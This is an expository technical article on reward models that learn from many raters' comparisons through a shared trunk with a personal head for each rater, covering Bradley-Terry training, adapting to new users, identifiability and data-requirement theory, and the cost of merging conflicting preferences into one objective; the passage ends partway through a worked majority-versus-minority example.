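# Learning a shared reward representation from many people's preferences, and what happens when their values conflict

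## How one reward model learns from many people: a shared trunk with a head for each

A reward model is a neural network that takes in something an AI system has produced, such as an answer to a question or the path of a robot arm, and outputs a number for how good it is. Developers then train the system towards behaviour that scores highly. When the scores are based on human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it accounts for much of the way chatbots talk.

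The judgements used to train a reward model usually come from many people, who want different things. Most reward models learn a single scoring rule from all the judgements combined. Another design gives each person a small part of the network, called a head, and has everyone share the rest, called the trunk. If the trunk learns to represent what people in general attend to, a few judgements from a new person should be enough to work out what that person likes. How well this works depends on who the original people were and what they disagreed about.

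### From comparisons to a reward

A reward function r assigns a number to every possible behaviour. For many tasks nobody can write such a function down, though people can tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the work that brought this idea to deep networks, a human overseer looks at two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Each such judgement is a comparison, and whoever makes it is a rater. (A rater can also be a program that stands in for a person.)

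Some rule has to link the comparisons to the rewards. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the rater is as likely to pick one as the other. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of picking A, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero.

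Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices become probable under this rule. Misfit is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the rater chose. If the model gave A an 88% chance, the loss is 0.13 when the rater chose A and 2.13 when the rater chose B. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as each number inside the network changes, and training repeatedly moves those numbers slightly against the gradient.

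### One function for everybody, or a head for each

The ordinary design adds up this loss over all comparisons, regardless of who made them, and fits one function r, called a pooled reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares this to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of the population's. In its example, 51% of people prefer the first of two answers and 49% prefer the second. Always giving the majority's answer displeases 49% of users every time, while alternating in proportion to those shares displeases everyone about half the time. A system that chooses its answer according to who the user is can do better than either.

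The pooled fit for this pair is a reward difference of ln(51/49), or about 0.04. People who could hardly tell the two answers apart would produce the same number. Even for one person, a single score compresses many dimensions into one number, which *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book course lists among the defects of preference data. Pooling provides more data for fitting one reward function, but it also merges different people's preferences. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies the related problem of inferring rewards from observed decisions, finds that naively pooled methods gain a wider view only by discarding the differences between tasks.

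The alternative starts from the observation that people can weigh the same things differently. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on robot learning, describes a household robot that brings its owner a mug of coffee. Some days the owner wants the mug carried low over the table so that it won't break if it slips. On other days steam from a meal interferes with the robot's sensors, and the mug should stay high. The robot should keep a full mug away from the laptop but may carry an espresso close to it. The reward changes from case to case, or from owner to owner, but it depends on the same features, such as height above the table and distance from the laptop.

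So the network splits in two. The trunk, which all raters share, turns a behaviour y into a list of d numbers, the embedding φ(y), and d is the embedding's dimension. Each rater h has a head, which in the simplest case is just a list of d weights, w_h. The rater's reward is the inner product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up):

r_h(y) = φ(y) · w_h

If the embedding held exactly the height of the mug and its distance from the laptop, a rater with weights (−1, +2) would like the mug low and, twice as strongly, far from the laptop. Nobody tells the trunk that these are the features, and nobody has to put them into words. They have to emerge from the comparisons, through a loss that runs over all raters h and over every comparison j that each of them made:

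L = − Σ_h Σ_j log σ( w_h · [φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)] )

Training fits the trunk and heads together, with each comparison adjusting one head and the whole trunk. Barreto and colleagues print their version of the training objective without the σ, evidently by mistake, since an inner product can be negative and a negative number has no real logarithm. To match each comparison to the right head, the dataset must record who gave each label. An anonymous number per rater is enough. Barreto and colleagues call this a small extra requirement, which is fair for anyone collecting new data, but an existing dataset can't be used this way if its publishers removed those numbers.

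The trunk is far larger than each head. Barreto and colleagues used a language model with about two billion parameters as the trunk and replaced its final layer, which had output a single reward, with one that had d outputs. Each head then had d weights, for instance 32. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the theoretical version, and its simplest case, where rewards are linear, shows how sharing a trunk reduces the number of weights. Fitting a separate linear reward for each of N raters on D raw features takes N × D weights. A shared linear trunk that compresses the features to d numbers takes D × d weights, plus N × d for the heads. With 1,000 raters, 2,000 raw features and an embedding of dimension 10, that makes 30,000 weights instead of two million.

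If d is too small, the embedding cannot represent everything the raters care about. Barreto and colleagues warn that if d and the trunk are both too large, the model can become a set of independent reward models within one network, with no general features to reuse for a new rater.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls a shared representation with linear heads the standard model in work on personalization. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) modifies this model by writing each person's weights as a population part plus a personal deviation, with a penalty that keeps both small. Setting every deviation to zero leaves one reward for the whole population, so researchers can measure how much the personal parts contribute without training a second model.

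A head can also be a small neural network. When Bobu and colleagues tested embeddings on new preferences in their simplest robot world, they placed a network with two layers of 128 units on top of an embedding of six numbers. This head has about 17,500 parameters, compared with six weights for a linear one. It can express conditions, such as wanting the mug near the laptop only when it is high above the table, even if no number in the embedding represents that combination. A linear head can only take a weighted sum of the trunk's outputs, whereas a neural head can recover features that are mixed together in the embedding, so good predictions from a neural head are weaker evidence that the trunk has separated the features. And 17,500 parameters are a lot to fit from one person's answers. Barreto and colleagues favour linear heads because a few answers are enough to fit them reliably, and because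 designers can read the weights or add hand-made features, for example for factuality, beside the learned ones. Perhaps the main reason, in their view, is that a plain list of weights makes it easy to adapt the language model to a user once the reward has been adapted.

### How disagreement can teach the trunk

The reason for giving each rater a separate head is that two raters can disagree about the same pair of answers. For example, Mara may prefer answer A while Tom prefers answer B. If the trunk embeds each answer as a single number φ, the difference between the two embeddings is δ = φ(A) − φ(B).

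Suppose first that Mara and Tom share one head with weight 1, so the model assigns both the reward difference δ. Mara's comparison contributes −σ(−δ) to the gradient on δ, and Tom's contributes +σ(δ). At δ = 0 these are −0.5 and +0.5, and they cancel. If δ moves away from zero, gradient descent moves it back. Training therefore makes the trunk represent A and B as equivalent, even though the raters' choices show that they can tell the two apart.

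Now suppose Mara has a head of +1 and Tom has a head of −1. Tom's reward difference is −δ, so he picks B with probability σ(δ), the same probability that Mara picks A. Both comparisons now contribute −σ(−δ) to the gradient. Their total is negative, and training moves against the gradient, so δ grows.

| Embedding difference δ | One shared head: Mara + Tom | Total | Heads +1 and −1: Mara + Tom | Total |
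|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 + 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 − 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.27 + 0.73 | +0.46 | −0.27 − 0.27 | −0.54 |
| 2 | −0.12 + 0.88 | +0.76 | −0.12 − 0.12 | −0.24 |

Because Mara and Tom disagree and each has their own head, their preferences push the trunk in the same direction, toward representing whatever distinguishes A from B.

The example assumes heads that already have opposite signs, but in practice training has to produce them. If Mara's head starts at m and Tom's at t, the gradient on δ at zero is −(m − t)/2. Random starting values of 0.3 and 0.1 give a gradient of −0.1, which is small but enough to make δ positive. Mara's comparison then raises her weight, and Tom's lowers his until it passes below zero. These changes in turn strengthen the push on δ. If the two heads start exactly equal, nothing moves, just as with a shared head. A neural head works in much the same way,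 with its local slope in place of the weight.

One pair proves little, because Tom may have misread the question. If he did, a head of −1 will be wrong about him on the next pair of the same sort. The mechanism needs Tom to disagree repeatedly, and in the same direction, when the same feature is at stake. Careless errors go in both directions and leave his weight near zero. The value of separate heads therefore depends largely on whether real raters disagree consistently or just make mistakes, which is an empirical question.

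Two targets can help a network learn each other through a shared layer even when neither is useful for predicting the other. *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (Caruana and de Sa, 1996) demonstrates this with a small network trained to compute a function of the sum of two quantities, which it received only in binary code. The second target was a function of the difference between the same quantities, so the targets resemble two raters who agree about one feature and have opposite preferences about another. The two targets are practically uncorrelated, and giving the network the second as an extra input barely changed its error (0.0647 against 0.0648). Training it to predict the second target as an extra output cut the error to 0.0631, because either target requires the shared layer to decode both quantities. The improvement was under 3%, on a toy problem with 50 training examples.

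### Fitting a new user

A new user is a person who gave no training data. Fitting a head for that person is called adaptation, and in the standard version the trunk stays frozen. The new user compares some pairs, and the trunk computes two embeddings for each pair. The difference between the embeddings is a list of d numbers, which is labeled with the user's choice. Fitting the head means finding the d weights that make these labels most probable, which is logistic regression. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

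In the coffee robot example, a new user may need to answer only a few questions. Suppose the embedding consists of a path's height and its distance from the laptop. If she prefers the higher of two paths that are equally far from the laptop, her weight on height is positive. If she prefers the nearer of two paths at the same height, her weight on distance is negative. If she also prefers a path that is one unit higher and one unit farther away than the alternative, height matters more to her than distance. These three comparisons determine the signs of the weights and their order of importance, but not how large they are. Because the comparisons don't contradict each other, larger weights always fit them better, so practical methods need to limit the weights. Park and colleagues, for example, cap the length of the weight vector.

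No number of comparisons can recover a preference about something the embedding omits. If a new rater dislikes the motor's noise but the trunk doesn't represent noise, her head can at best learn to use something that tends to accompany noise. What the trunk omits depends on the training raters, especially their coverage of the reward space, meaning how fully their preferences span the preferences people could have. A model can predict further comparisons by its training raters but fail to predict those of people outside the training set, so Barreto and colleagues test the two separately.

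Freezing the trunk is also not always best. Bobu and colleagues found that embeddings trained on preferences did better when a new person's comparisons could change the trunk too. Embeddings trained on people's judgements of which behaviours are similar did better with the trunk frozen. A plausible explanation is that the preference-trained trunks had missed or distorted something that each new person's comparisons then had to correct. But if the trunk can change, fitting a new person is no longer a convex problem, and every user needs a separate copy of the trunk.

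Other methods change how the head gets its weights. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a common starting point for the weights, then adapts them to each user in one or a few gradient steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) replaces this fitting with a second network, trained to map a user's few comparisons to weights in a single pass. Both still need a trunk that provides the right features.

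### Three uses of the trained model

A developer can use such a model for quite different purposes, and success at one does not imply success at another.

The most modest use of the trained model is to discard the heads and keep the trunk as a pretrained embedding for learning other rewards or tasks. Bobu and colleagues test whether this embedding contains the features that matter by measuring how well a linear formula can recover them from it. They run this test in simulation, where they know the true features.

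Alternatively, the developer can keep the heads and use each one as a personal reward for one user. The developer can test these rewards by comparing their held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in training that a model predicts correctly, with that of a pooled reward on the same people. The developer can then use a personal reward to pick the best of several candidate answers for that user. Barreto and colleagues also point to methods that produce a policy, or way of behaving, for any set of weights supplied at the time of use. With these methods, a company doesn't need to train a separate system for each customer.

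The third use is to merge the personal rewards into one objective for a system that serves everybody. Park and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and approach it with social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. They also consider raters who exaggerate to shift the result in their favor. The simplest way to merge linear heads is to average their weights. Mara's +1 and Tom's −1 average to zero, so the feature that the trunk learned from their disagreement drops out of the objective. Separate heads let a developer see the conflict before deciding what to do about it, but the developer needs some other basis for making that decision.

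### Where the design comes from

The idea of putting several outputs on shared layers is much older than RLHF. Caruana (1993), in *Multitask Learning: A Knowledge-Based Source of Inductive Bias*, named the approach of training one network on several related tasks at once so that each task helps the others. Caruana (1994), in *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, identified five ways the tasks help each other and traced them all to the summing of the tasks' gradients at the shared layer, as in Mara and Tom's arithmetic.

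*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), the fullest early account, reports 15 to 30% less error on a simulated steering task when the network also had to predict things like the position of the road's edges. To check that the content of the extra tasks was responsible, Caruana shuffled their labels at random among the training examples, and the benefit disappeared. Every steering image was labeled for all nine tasks, but a rater usually judges only a small share of the pairs, so each rater's head sees far less data than the trunk does.

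*Learning latent state representation for speeding up exploration* (Vezzani, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses a network with a head for each task to predict rewards in reinforcement learning. A simulated robot arm had to push a particular object to a target among other objects, and the tasks differed in the starting positions and the target's location. The shared layers were designed to output fewer numbers than they took in, so that they would keep only what mattered for reward. On ten new tasks, the arm used the resulting embedding to guide its exploration and learned almost as well as one whose designers had specified which object mattered. This is the first of the three uses, with the heads discarded. The network had an easier problem than any model of human preferences does, because it trained on the rewards themselves. A comparison gives only which of two rewards is larger, and human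 comparisons are not always reliable even about that.

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether the design still works on comparisons from people who disagree. Mathematical theory gives conditions under which the raters' comparisons determine the embedding, and shows what is lost when their objectives are merged. Experiments with simulated raters, which are programs that answer from a known reward function, let researchers check the learned reward against the true one. Data from real raters show whether human disagreement has the structure that the theory and simulations assume. The simulation studies report large gains from personal heads, but a careful 2026 study of two real datasets finds none.

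## Theory: when many raters' comparisons reveal a common embedding

Training pushes the trunk to represent a feature only if the raters' heads use it. How much the trunk helps a new user therefore depends on how widely the training raters' weights vary. A two-feature example shows this effect, and the theorems extend it to embeddings of any dimension.

### Two features and two raters

In the household robot example, paths differ in height and in distance from the laptop. Suppose every rater gives the two features equal weight, so that each rater's weights are a multiple of (1, 1). The multiple is larger for raters who feel more strongly, but every rater's reward depends only on the sum of height and distance. A trunk that outputs just this one number is therefore enough to predict every rater's comparisons as well as any model could.

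A new user has weights (1, −1), so she likes the mug high and near the laptop. Path A has height 3 and distance 1, and path B has height 1 and distance 3. Her rewards are 2 and −2, so under the Bradley-Terry model she picks A 98% of the time. The trunk outputs 4 for both paths, so any head on top of it, linear or neural, must give them the same reward and predict a 50% chance that she picks A, however many questions she answers. A trunk built from a pretrained language model may happen to retain the missing difference, but the raters' comparisons don't require it to. Held-out accuracy on the original raters would not reveal the problem.

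Two raters with weights (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1) do span the plane. The new user's weights are a combination of theirs, since (1, −1) = 10.5 × (1, 0.9) − 9.5 × (1, 1.1), and her reward is the same combination of their rewards. But the large multipliers amplify errors in the estimated rewards. If the estimates of the two raters' rewards have independent errors of variance s², the error in hers has variance (10.5² + 9.5²)s², or about 200s². With raters (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would be 2s². Variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so it takes about 100 times as many comparisons from the similar pair to estimate her reward equally well.

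In general, the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the raters' weights measure this. Each squared singular value is how much weight the raters together put on one of a set of perpendicular directions. The squared values are 4.01 and 0.01 for the similar pair, and both are 1 for the perpendicular pair.

| Weights of the two raters | Smaller squared singular value | Share of random pairs on which they disagree | Error variance for a user (1, 1) | Error variance for a user (1, −1) |
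|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 0% | 0.5s² | unlimited |
| (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1) | 0.01 | 3% | 0.5s² | 200s² |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 50% | 2s² | 2s² |

The disagreement column assumes that raters make no mistakes and that the difference between two paths points in a random direction. Under these assumptions, the similar raters disagree on only 3% of pairs of paths, and those pairs provide most of the information that distinguishes height from distance. A modest rate of careless answers would obscure that information. The next column shows that, for a user who resembles them, the similar raters are four times as informative as the perpendicular raters, which is why a narrow group of raters can look like a good choice.

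These figures treat the raters' weights as known, whereas a real trunk has to learn the features and weights together from a much larger set of raw inputs. For that situation, *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) uses Wedin's theorem. Suppose the raters' true weights on the raw inputs lie in a plane, and the estimated weight matrix differs from the true one by an error of size e. The sine of the angle between the learned plane and the true one is then at most 2e/σ, where σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the true matrix. This form of the bound holds only when e is below about 0.29σ. If σ is 0.1 instead of 1, the bound is ten times larger, and because e shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, offsetting this takes 100 times as many. The learner in that paper observes rewards directly. Comparisons carry less information, so learning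 from human raters should take even more observations.

### Why a single dimension has no fixed meaning

Even unlimited data from very different raters cannot determine the embedding completely. Let M be any invertible d × d matrix. Replace the embedding φ(y) with Mφ(y), and replace each rater's weights w_h with (M⁻¹)ᵀw_h. The new reward is

(Mφ(y)) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀw_h) = φ(y)ᵀ Mᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ w_h = φ(y) · w_h

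No reward has changed, so no choice probability has changed, and no comparison by any rater could favour one version over the other.

If the raters' weights span all d dimensions, this is the only freedom left apart from a constant shift, which cancels out of every comparison. To see why, suppose two models give every rater the same choice probabilities on every pair. Pick d raters whose weights are linearly independent in the first model and stack those weights as the rows of a matrix W. Let W′ hold the same raters' weights in the second model. Choice probabilities fix reward differences, so for any two behaviours y and z

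W[φ(y) − φ(z)] = W′[φ′(y) − φ′(z)]

If the differences φ(y) − φ(z) span all d dimensions, W′ must also be invertible. Multiplying by its inverse shows that the second embedding is the first transformed by the same matrix, W′⁻¹W, for every pair. If the raters span fewer than d dimensions, the argument fails at the first step because W has no inverse, and the comparisons don't determine the embedding in the directions the raters don't cover.

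The training objective therefore doesn't justify reading individual dimensions of the embedding as human values. Suppose one trained network outputs height and distance, and another outputs their sum and their difference (height minus distance). The rater who had weights (−1, +2) in the first network has weights (0.5, −1.5) in the second, and both networks predict her comparisons equally well. She dislikes height, yet her weight on the sum, which rises with height, is positive. Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each dimension as a criterion that people use and each weight as how much a rater cares about it. The objective supports a weaker claim, that the dimensions together span the criteria on which the raters differ.

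The choice of M does not affect the predicted rewards, whether some head can fit a given new user, the reward obtained by averaging the raters' heads, or the result of Bobu and colleagues' linear test for known features. It can change the angle between two raters' heads, so a developer who groups raters by the similarity of their heads may get groups that reflect arbitrary details of training. Identifying what a dimension represents requires further information, such as hand-labeled features or an assumption that each rater cares about only a few things.

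The singular values also depend on the choice of M. Choosing M = W turns the weights (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which raises the smaller squared singular value from 0.01 to 1 even though the raters are no more diverse than before. The embedding now consists of their two rewards, which nearly always rise and fall together, so the near-redundancy that was in the heads is now in the embedding. A measure of coverage computed from trained heads therefore means little unless something fixes the scale of the embedding.

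### What diversity buys: the theorem of Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that if two trunks give nearly the same rewards for a diverse set of raters, their embeddings differ only by an orthonormal map. Such a map is a rotation or reflection, so it preserves lengths, angles and singular values. They prove that the assumption holds for linear trunks with orthonormal rows when the raw features vary in every direction, but they do not prove it for neural trunks.

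Their diversity assumption is that the smallest squared singular value of the N raters' weight matrix is at least a constant times N/d. If every rater's weights have length 1, the squared singular values add up to N, so their average is N/d. The assumption then means that no direction may receive much less than an equal share of the raters' weight. For the raters (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1), the smaller squared singular value is half a percent of the average.

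The proof goes in stages. Maximum likelihood on everyone's comparisons gives rewards that are close to the true ones on average over the raters. Diversity and the uniqueness assumption turn this into closeness of the embeddings, up to a rotation, with an error that shrinks with the total number of comparisons. With the trunk pinned down, each rater's head is a problem with only d unknowns. The last stage trains a policy for each rater cautiously, by assuming the worst reward that is still compatible with that rater's data. With n comparisons per rater, and leaving out constants and a small regularization term, the result is

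(shortfall)² ≤ C² × [ d · log 𝒩 / (N · n) + (d + log(N/δ)) / n ]

The shortfall is how much less reward the rater gets from the learned policy than from the best one. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. C measures how well the compared behaviours represent the best policy's behaviour. 𝒩 is the number of reward models needed to approximate every model in the class, and its logarithm grows roughly with the number of weights to be learned.

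All raters share the first term in the brackets, whose denominator N · n is the total number of comparisons. The other term depends on one rater's own n comparisons, so recruiting more raters does not reduce it. Park and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can bring the shortfall below a multiple of √(d/n).

For a linear trunk, log 𝒩 is proportional to the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. In the earlier example with 1,000 raters and an embedding of dimension 10, sharing a trunk therefore cuts the first term by a factor of about 67, to about 300/n. This is still far above the 10/n in the lower bound. Adding raters reduces the term only to 100/n, because each rater's head adds more weights. This creates a gap of √d between the theorem's guarantee and the lower bound, and Park and colleagues leave closing it to future work.

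A new user gets almost the same guarantee if her true reward is linear in the same embedding. The bound adds the trunk's shared error to a personal term of about d/n, where n is now the number of comparisons she makes. With good coverage, her comparisons are needed only to learn her head, since the features are already learned. If she answers 30 questions and the embedding has dimension 32, the personal term is about 1 before any constants, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Simulations by Barreto and colleagues with heads of this size do better than the bound, as one would expect from a worst-case theorem.

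The constants in the bound grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, because a rater who was almost certain to choose A reveals little by choosing it. In the Bradley-Terry model, the personal term is multiplied by about 70 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, and by about 3,000 when they lie between −2 and 2. So the theorem describes how the error shrinks, but it can't be used to decide how many people to recruit.

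When each rater has made too few comparisons to train a separate head, Park and colleagues fit a small number of heads and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their comparisons. Each head is then trained on more data, but the error bound gains a term for how much raters who share a head differ from each other. Using more heads shrinks this term but enlarges the terms that come from scarce data. The guarantee is also weaker because the shortfall scales with the fourth root of the bracketed terms instead of the square root.

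### Where the diversity assumption comes from, and doing without it

The assumption comes from the theory of transfer learning, which studies when training on some tasks helps with others. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning: The Importance of Task Diversity* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) covers general representations and loss functions. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2021) covers linear representations with squared error, where diverse source tasks sharply reduce the data needed for a new one. Park and colleagues adopted the assumption, replacing tasks with raters, and extended the analysis to comparisons and to trunks that need not be linear. To their knowledge, existing techniques did not give an error of order 1/n for that combination.

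A developer cannot easily check the condition, because it concerns the raters' true weights. *Beyond Task Diversity* (Duong, Wang and Zhang, 2025) also calls it hard to verify and says it may not hold in practice. The paper studies a recommender system that serves users one after another and receives a noisy reward for each item it shows. Its algorithm, BOSS, doesn't assume that the users seen so far cover the space. For each user, BOSS explores all the raw dimensions with some fixed probability, which gives it a chance to find a direction that earlier users didn't reveal. Otherwise it explores only within the learned subspace.

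This protection is expensive. With N users, τ rounds per user, D raw dimensions and a true subspace of dimension d, the total regret, meaning the reward lost compared with always showing the best item, is of order

Nd√τ + N^(2/3) τ^(2/3) D d^(1/3) + ND² + τdD

up to logarithmic factors. Treating each user separately costs about ND√τ. Comparing the terms shows that the shared approach wins only if N exceeds roughly d√τ and τ exceeds roughly D². Even with 20 raw dimensions, each user would have to interact about 400 times. The guarantee suits a service that people use daily, and offers little to one that hopes to learn a person's taste from 30 comparisons. The idea behind it may still carry over: a developer who doubts the coverage of the training raters can ask some new users about differences that the present embedding ignores, and let their answers change the trunk.

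### Users the model already knows

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* studies a system that repeatedly serves a fixed, finite set of users. In each round, one user asks a question, the system shows a few answers, she picks one, and the system refits the trunk and all the heads. The round's regret is how much less reward she would get from the answer the current model ranks first for her than from her true favourite. The question is when the total regret stays below some fixed number forever, so that the system eventually stops making mistakes that lose users much reward.

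Not every error in the trunk matters for this, since one that leaves everybody's favourite in first place costs nothing. The paper's diversity condition therefore looks only at wrong models that would cost users at least some minimum amount and whose heads are close to the true heads. Let g(y) be the difference between the wrong embedding of answer y and the true one. The condition concerns the average, over users and answers, of the squared change in reward that this difference causes:

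E[(w_h · g(y))²] = E[g(y)ᵀ G g(y)], where G is the average of w_h w_hᵀ over users

The condition requires this quantity to stay above a fixed positive number no matter how close the wrong heads are to the true ones. In other words, any trunk error that changes somebody's best answer must also noticeably change the users' rewards. Having heads that span all d dimensions is sufficient for the condition to hold, but not necessary.

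The case for sufficiency is that each costly wrong model then fits the comparisons worse than the true one by a fixed margin. The chance that such a model still fits best after t rounds falls exponentially in t, and the expected number of costly rounds is finite. For necessity, suppose the condition fails. Two possible truths then exist that lead to almost the same choices but to different best answers. Until the data separate them, any learner must be wrong under one of the two, and the paper derives a total regret that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. (This covers learners that never stray more than a fixed factor from the original system's probabilities for each answer.)

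Both halves require two assumptions beyond linear heads. The true model must belong to a compact family in which rewards vary continuously with the parameters. Each user's favourite answer must also beat every other answer by some minimum margin, under every model in the family. The margin excludes near ties and continuous choices such as robot paths, where a slightly different path is always almost as good.

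Under these assumptions, however, the diversity condition always holds. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves from the two assumptions alone that every wrong model that harms existing users fits the data worse by a fixed margin. A theorem there shows that such a margin exists exactly when the diversity condition holds. The logarithmic lower bound therefore never applies, and the condition is "necessary" only in the sense that it is always true. This is because a trunk error that changes no existing user's reward harms no existing user. For example, a trunk that confuses height with distance but gets their sum right gives none of the raters with weights (1, 1) a worse path. It harms the new user with weights (1, −1), but the theorem covers only existing users.

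The paper simulates ten users, with 10-dimensional embeddings and 100 questions per user, each with 100 possible answers. The three runs lasted 400,000 rounds each and differed in how strongly the system favoured answers it rated highly. In all three, nearly all the regret came early. In one run, total regret reached 37,805 and the last mistake came at round 102,781, after roughly 10,000 comparisons per user. In another, total regret rose only from 40,630 to 40,902 over the second half, though mistakes continued until round 379,720. All three runs used the same users, whose heads were diverse, and the favourite answer always led by at least 1 unit of reward. The results are consistent with diversity being sufficient, but they cannot test whether it is necessary, since no run lacked it.

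Coverage therefore matters mainly for people outside the training group. For people inside it, the important limit is how much data each has given.

### More raters, or more comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues look at the same question from the side of data collection. Suppose a developer draws N raters at random from the people the system is meant to serve and gets n comparisons from each. How far can a model's average loss on these data be from its average loss over the whole population? They rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1 and split its variance into two parts. The within-rater variance V_w is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people. The between-rater variance V_b is how much people's average losses differ from each other. For a model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

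(1/3N) × [ g + √( g² + 18gN(V_w/n + V_b) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

Collecting more comparisons per rater shrinks V_w/n but does not change V_b, so with a fixed number of raters the bound has a floor, however many labels they provide. Suppose V_w = 0.04, V_b = 0.01, the confidence is 95%, and the developer can afford 1,000 labels.

| Raters | Labels from each | Bound on the gap | Bound with unlimited labels from each | 1.96 standard errors, with 1,000 labels |
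|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

With ten raters, the bound is already at its floor at 100 labels each. A hundred raters with ten labels each give a much lower bound for the same money, and for a fixed total number of labels the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different draw. The last column gives the usual normal approximation, which is much lower for ten raters. Most of the 0.273 bound for ten raters would remain even if everyone had the same average loss, because the proof treats each rater's average as a single observation and uses an inequality that is loose for so few observations. Both calculations give the same ordering, and both have a floor whenever people differ.

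When a model is chosen by training, Barreto and colleagues add a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models in the class. Personal heads enlarge the class. If everyone has the same preferences, the larger class brings no benefit, and a pooled reward will generally need less data. If people disagree, the best model with heads can have a much lower loss than the best one without them, which may justify the extra data.

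The formula does not account for the difficulty of fitting a head to one label. If a rater gives only one comparison, any trunk that assigns the two answers different embeddings can fit it, because the head can point along the difference between the embeddings or against it to match the rater's choice. All such trunks fit a dataset of single comparisons equally well, so they learn nothing from it about which features matter. The same is true with up to d comparisons per rater if their embedding differences are linearly independent. Some trunks can fit better than others only if there are more comparisons per rater, or if a penalty or prior restricts the heads.

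To apply their bound to the trunk, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting a head as part of the model. Before predicting each comparison, the model collects a separate batch of comparisons from the same person and fits a head to them. The advice to take one label per rater therefore means one label plus a batch for the head. This brings back Park and colleagues' personal term, which falls only with more comparisons from the same person.

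The two results call for enough labels per rater and enough raters, and a fixed budget forces a tradeoff between them. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the embedding has dimension d = 10. Ten raters would provide 100 labels each, which is enough to estimate each person's weights, but ten people barely span the space. With 100 raters, the space is easily spanned, but each person provides only 10 labels, or one per weight. A sensible plan is to collect several times d comparisons from each person and use the rest of the budget to add people. If that leaves too few people, the embedding can be made smaller.

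### Where the assumptions may give way

Linear heads are the easiest assumption to relax. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a full reward model for each rater and adds a correction to its weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, one shared by all raters and one personal. The shared matrix limits the directions in which the network can change, but a person's reward need not be a weighted sum of fixed features. The resulting policies are provably close to optimal, up to a bias term that depends on how much users' preferences differ and that more data does not remove. Giving up linear heads therefore weakens the guarantee, to a degree that depends on the same disagreement that makes personal models attractive.

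Park and colleagues and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* both assume that the true rewards belong to the model class. Real preferences will at best satisfy this assumption approximately. Maximum likelihood then finds the model in the class that best predicts the kinds of pairs the raters saw, and this model may predict poorly for other pairs or other people. A larger trunk and a larger d reduce the mismatch but raise the data requirements in every bound above. The bound of Barreto and colleagues only compares a model's loss on the sample with its loss in the population, so it does not need the assumption, but it also does not guarantee that either loss is small.

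Giving each rater one head also assumes that her preferences are stable. The owner of the coffee robot, for example, wants the mug low except when there is steam. If the trunk's input includes the steam, the trunk can represent the difference as a feature. If not, her comparisons contradict each other, and her head settles near an average that may never match what she wants on any given day. Tastes that drift over months have the same effect. More comparisons from her make the estimate of this average more precise, but no closer to what she wants today.

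Finally, the rater labels in the dataset must be correct. Even if the raters are as diverse as the theorems require, wrong labels can make the data under their names too similar. Shuffling the labels at random makes every supposed rater a mixture of the whole population, so all the heads converge to about the same weights and the weight matrix has only one direction left, as it did when every rater had weights proportional to (1, 1). Partial mixing, for example when a family shares an account, shrinks the differences between heads. If 30% of the comparisons under each name come from random other people, those differences shrink to roughly 70% of their true size, and the squared singular values that depend on them shrink to about half.

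## Theory: what is lost when conflicting preferences share one objective

More data shrinks most of the errors described so far, but merging conflicting preferences into one objective causes an error that remains however many comparisons the developer collects.

### A majority can win with the worse answer

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A above answer B by 2 units of reward, while the other 40% value B above A by 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone in the majority picks A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and someone in the minority picks A with probability σ(−4) = 0.018. The share of all comparisons that A wins is

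0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

A pooled reward fitted to these choices puts A above B by ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14. But A's average value is 0.4 lower than B's, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

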